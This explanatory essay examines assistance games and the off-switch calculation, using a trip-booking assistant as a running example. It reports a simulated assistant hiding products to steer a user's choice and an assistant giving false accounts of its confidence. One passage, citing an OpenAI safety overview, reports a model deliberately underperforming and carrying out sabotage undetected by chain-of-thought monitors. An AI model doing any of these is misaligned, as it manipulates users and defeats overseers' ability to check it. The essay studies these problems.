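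In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a noisily rational user chose among five products. Each product had one quality that only the user saw and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant knew nothing extra, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding some. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the user.

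### Does the machine's account match what drives it?

The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game gave truthful explanations because the researchers built them to. If the trip assistant estimates 0.4 but reports 0.8, the picture looks accurate but misleads the user, as in the case from the first section.

False reports also undermine the reason to wait for the user. If the assistant's description of a purchase leads the user to the wrong answer 30% of the time, then e = 0.3 in the off-switch calculation. For an assistant that is 60% confident, the gain from waiting falls from 0.4 to 0.1. An assistant that is 80% confident would do better to ignore the user, even though its own description caused the user's mistakes.

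Language models can describe their reasoning, but a plausible description may not match what produced the answer. Spizzirri points out that "transparency" can mean a clear explanation or a faithful one, and that a system trained to give clear explanations may never learn to give faithful ones. For example, an assistant might say it chose a flight for its low fare when it actually favours whichever flight is listed first. A developer could test this by changing the fare and the list order separately to see which changes the recommendation.

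Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing.

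These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A model can therefore become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. Evidence of good behaviour is less reassuring when bad behaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

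The tests measured whether monitors could catch misbehaviour, not whether an assistant accurately describes its estimate of a user. An assistant could pass every such test and still give a traveller the wrong reason for a recommendation. But if developers who see the full chain of thought cannot always tell what a model is doing, it is harder still for users who see only its answer.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

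### When the machine is wrong about the user

Even an honest machine with the right goal can misread its user. In earlier examples, a pragmatic machine mistook an ordinary choice for a lesson, and no first move by the user could correct the block-building robot.

The off-switch calculation shows how such a mistake can persist. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in a purchase and believes that the user errs 15% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. It buys without asking, for an average of 0.8, although waiting would have earned 0.88. Because it never asks, it never finds out how good the user's judgement is. If it instead believes that the user never errs, when the true figure is 20%, it waits and earns 0.7, although buying at once would have earned 0.8. This mistake loses slightly more per purchase, but the user stays in control and each answer gives the assistant evidence about their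 judgement. When designers are unsure how reliable users are, overestimating them therefore seems safer, at least when a wrong answer can do only limited harm.

A machine can sometimes detect that its model is failing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude from their analysis actions that would be very unlikely under every goal the robot considers, and note that a robot seeing one would typically lose confidence and not act. This helps when the user does something strange, but not when their behaviour fits a wrong hypothesis well.

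### What if no single reward function fits the user?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly make the key assumption that a person acts, at least approximately, according to a utility function, which here means the same as a reward function. Spizzirri rejects this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the machine in an assistance game is estimating a reward function that doesn't exist. It can represent uncertainty about which reward function the user has, but not the possibility that the user has none.

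Suppose a traveller can either visit a sick father or attend a daughter's graduation, and cannot say which matters more. The airline then takes €20 off the trip to see the father. If the traveller valued the two trips equally, the discount would make that trip the better choice, but most people would be as torn as before. A machine that assumes people are noisily rational can interpret the traveller's wavering only as a sign that the trips are almost equally valuable or as a mistake.

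*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers defenders of assistance games a reply, though it does not address Spizzirri directly. It accepts that some options are incomparable but faults the way developers collect preferences, since raters usually have to pick one option and can't say that neither is better. Forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look error-prone. A machine that mistakes such a person's answers for errors will have less reason, by the off-switch calculation, to wait for the person's decision.

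The proposed remedy is to model the person as having several utilities and keep the machine uncertain about all of them. In a common version, a person prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as well on every utility and better on at least one. The machine can then rule out a trip that is worse than another for both the father and the daughter, and leave the choice among the remaining trips to the traveller.

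Spizzirri argues that proposals of this kind only postpone the problem. When the machine acts, it must still weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which he says does not scale. Asking is less of a problem for a booking assistant, because its user is there to answer and few trips involve such a conflict. The objection is stronger against a machine that takes thousands of consequential actions without supervision, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited, closely monitored tools.

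Spizzirri also doubts that continual learning solves the problem, because the machine updates its estimate of the user's values but not the form of that estimate. An assistant with weights for time and price can revise them forever without discovering that the user now cares about emissions. Developers can add a weight for emissions once someone points this out. Spizzirri wants machines that can also revise the concepts in which they represent values, but says it is an open question whether anyone can build them. He does consider assistance games an improvement, because a machine that is uncertain about the user's values will defer to correction more readily than one that optimises a fixed target.

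### People outside the pair

An assistance game counts other people only as far as the user cares about them. Keeping options open, which seemed good in the earlier example of the robot that made a pie crust before it knew the filling, can therefore harm others. For example, a booking assistant might reserve seats on three refundable flights until the user decides. If this is worth 0.1 to the user but leaves other travellers worse off by 0.3 in total, the game counts only the 0.1. The assistant would reserve the seats even if both gaps were zero.

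In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this as a separate source of misalignment. He borrows the economists' idea of a principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and argues that a system can have the wrong objective, leave people unable to see what it is doing, or serve some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the rest. He notes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected by a system have the least opportunity to correct it. They can't switch it off, as the human can in the off-switch game.

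The paper that introduced the game suggests that the "human" could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race. But then someone has to decide what humanity's reward function is, and people disagree about that. Both Hadfield-Menell et al. and Emmons et al. leave games with several people to future work.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, in which institutions decide whose interests count and give affected people a way to contest the decision. This account is clearer about who is missing from the two-party model than about what to build. An airline rule against duplicate reservations would probably do more to prevent the seat hoarding than a better estimate of the user's values. Harder cases, such as an assistant that negotiates rent for a landlord, would need rules that neither the user nor the machine's developer has much incentive to propose.
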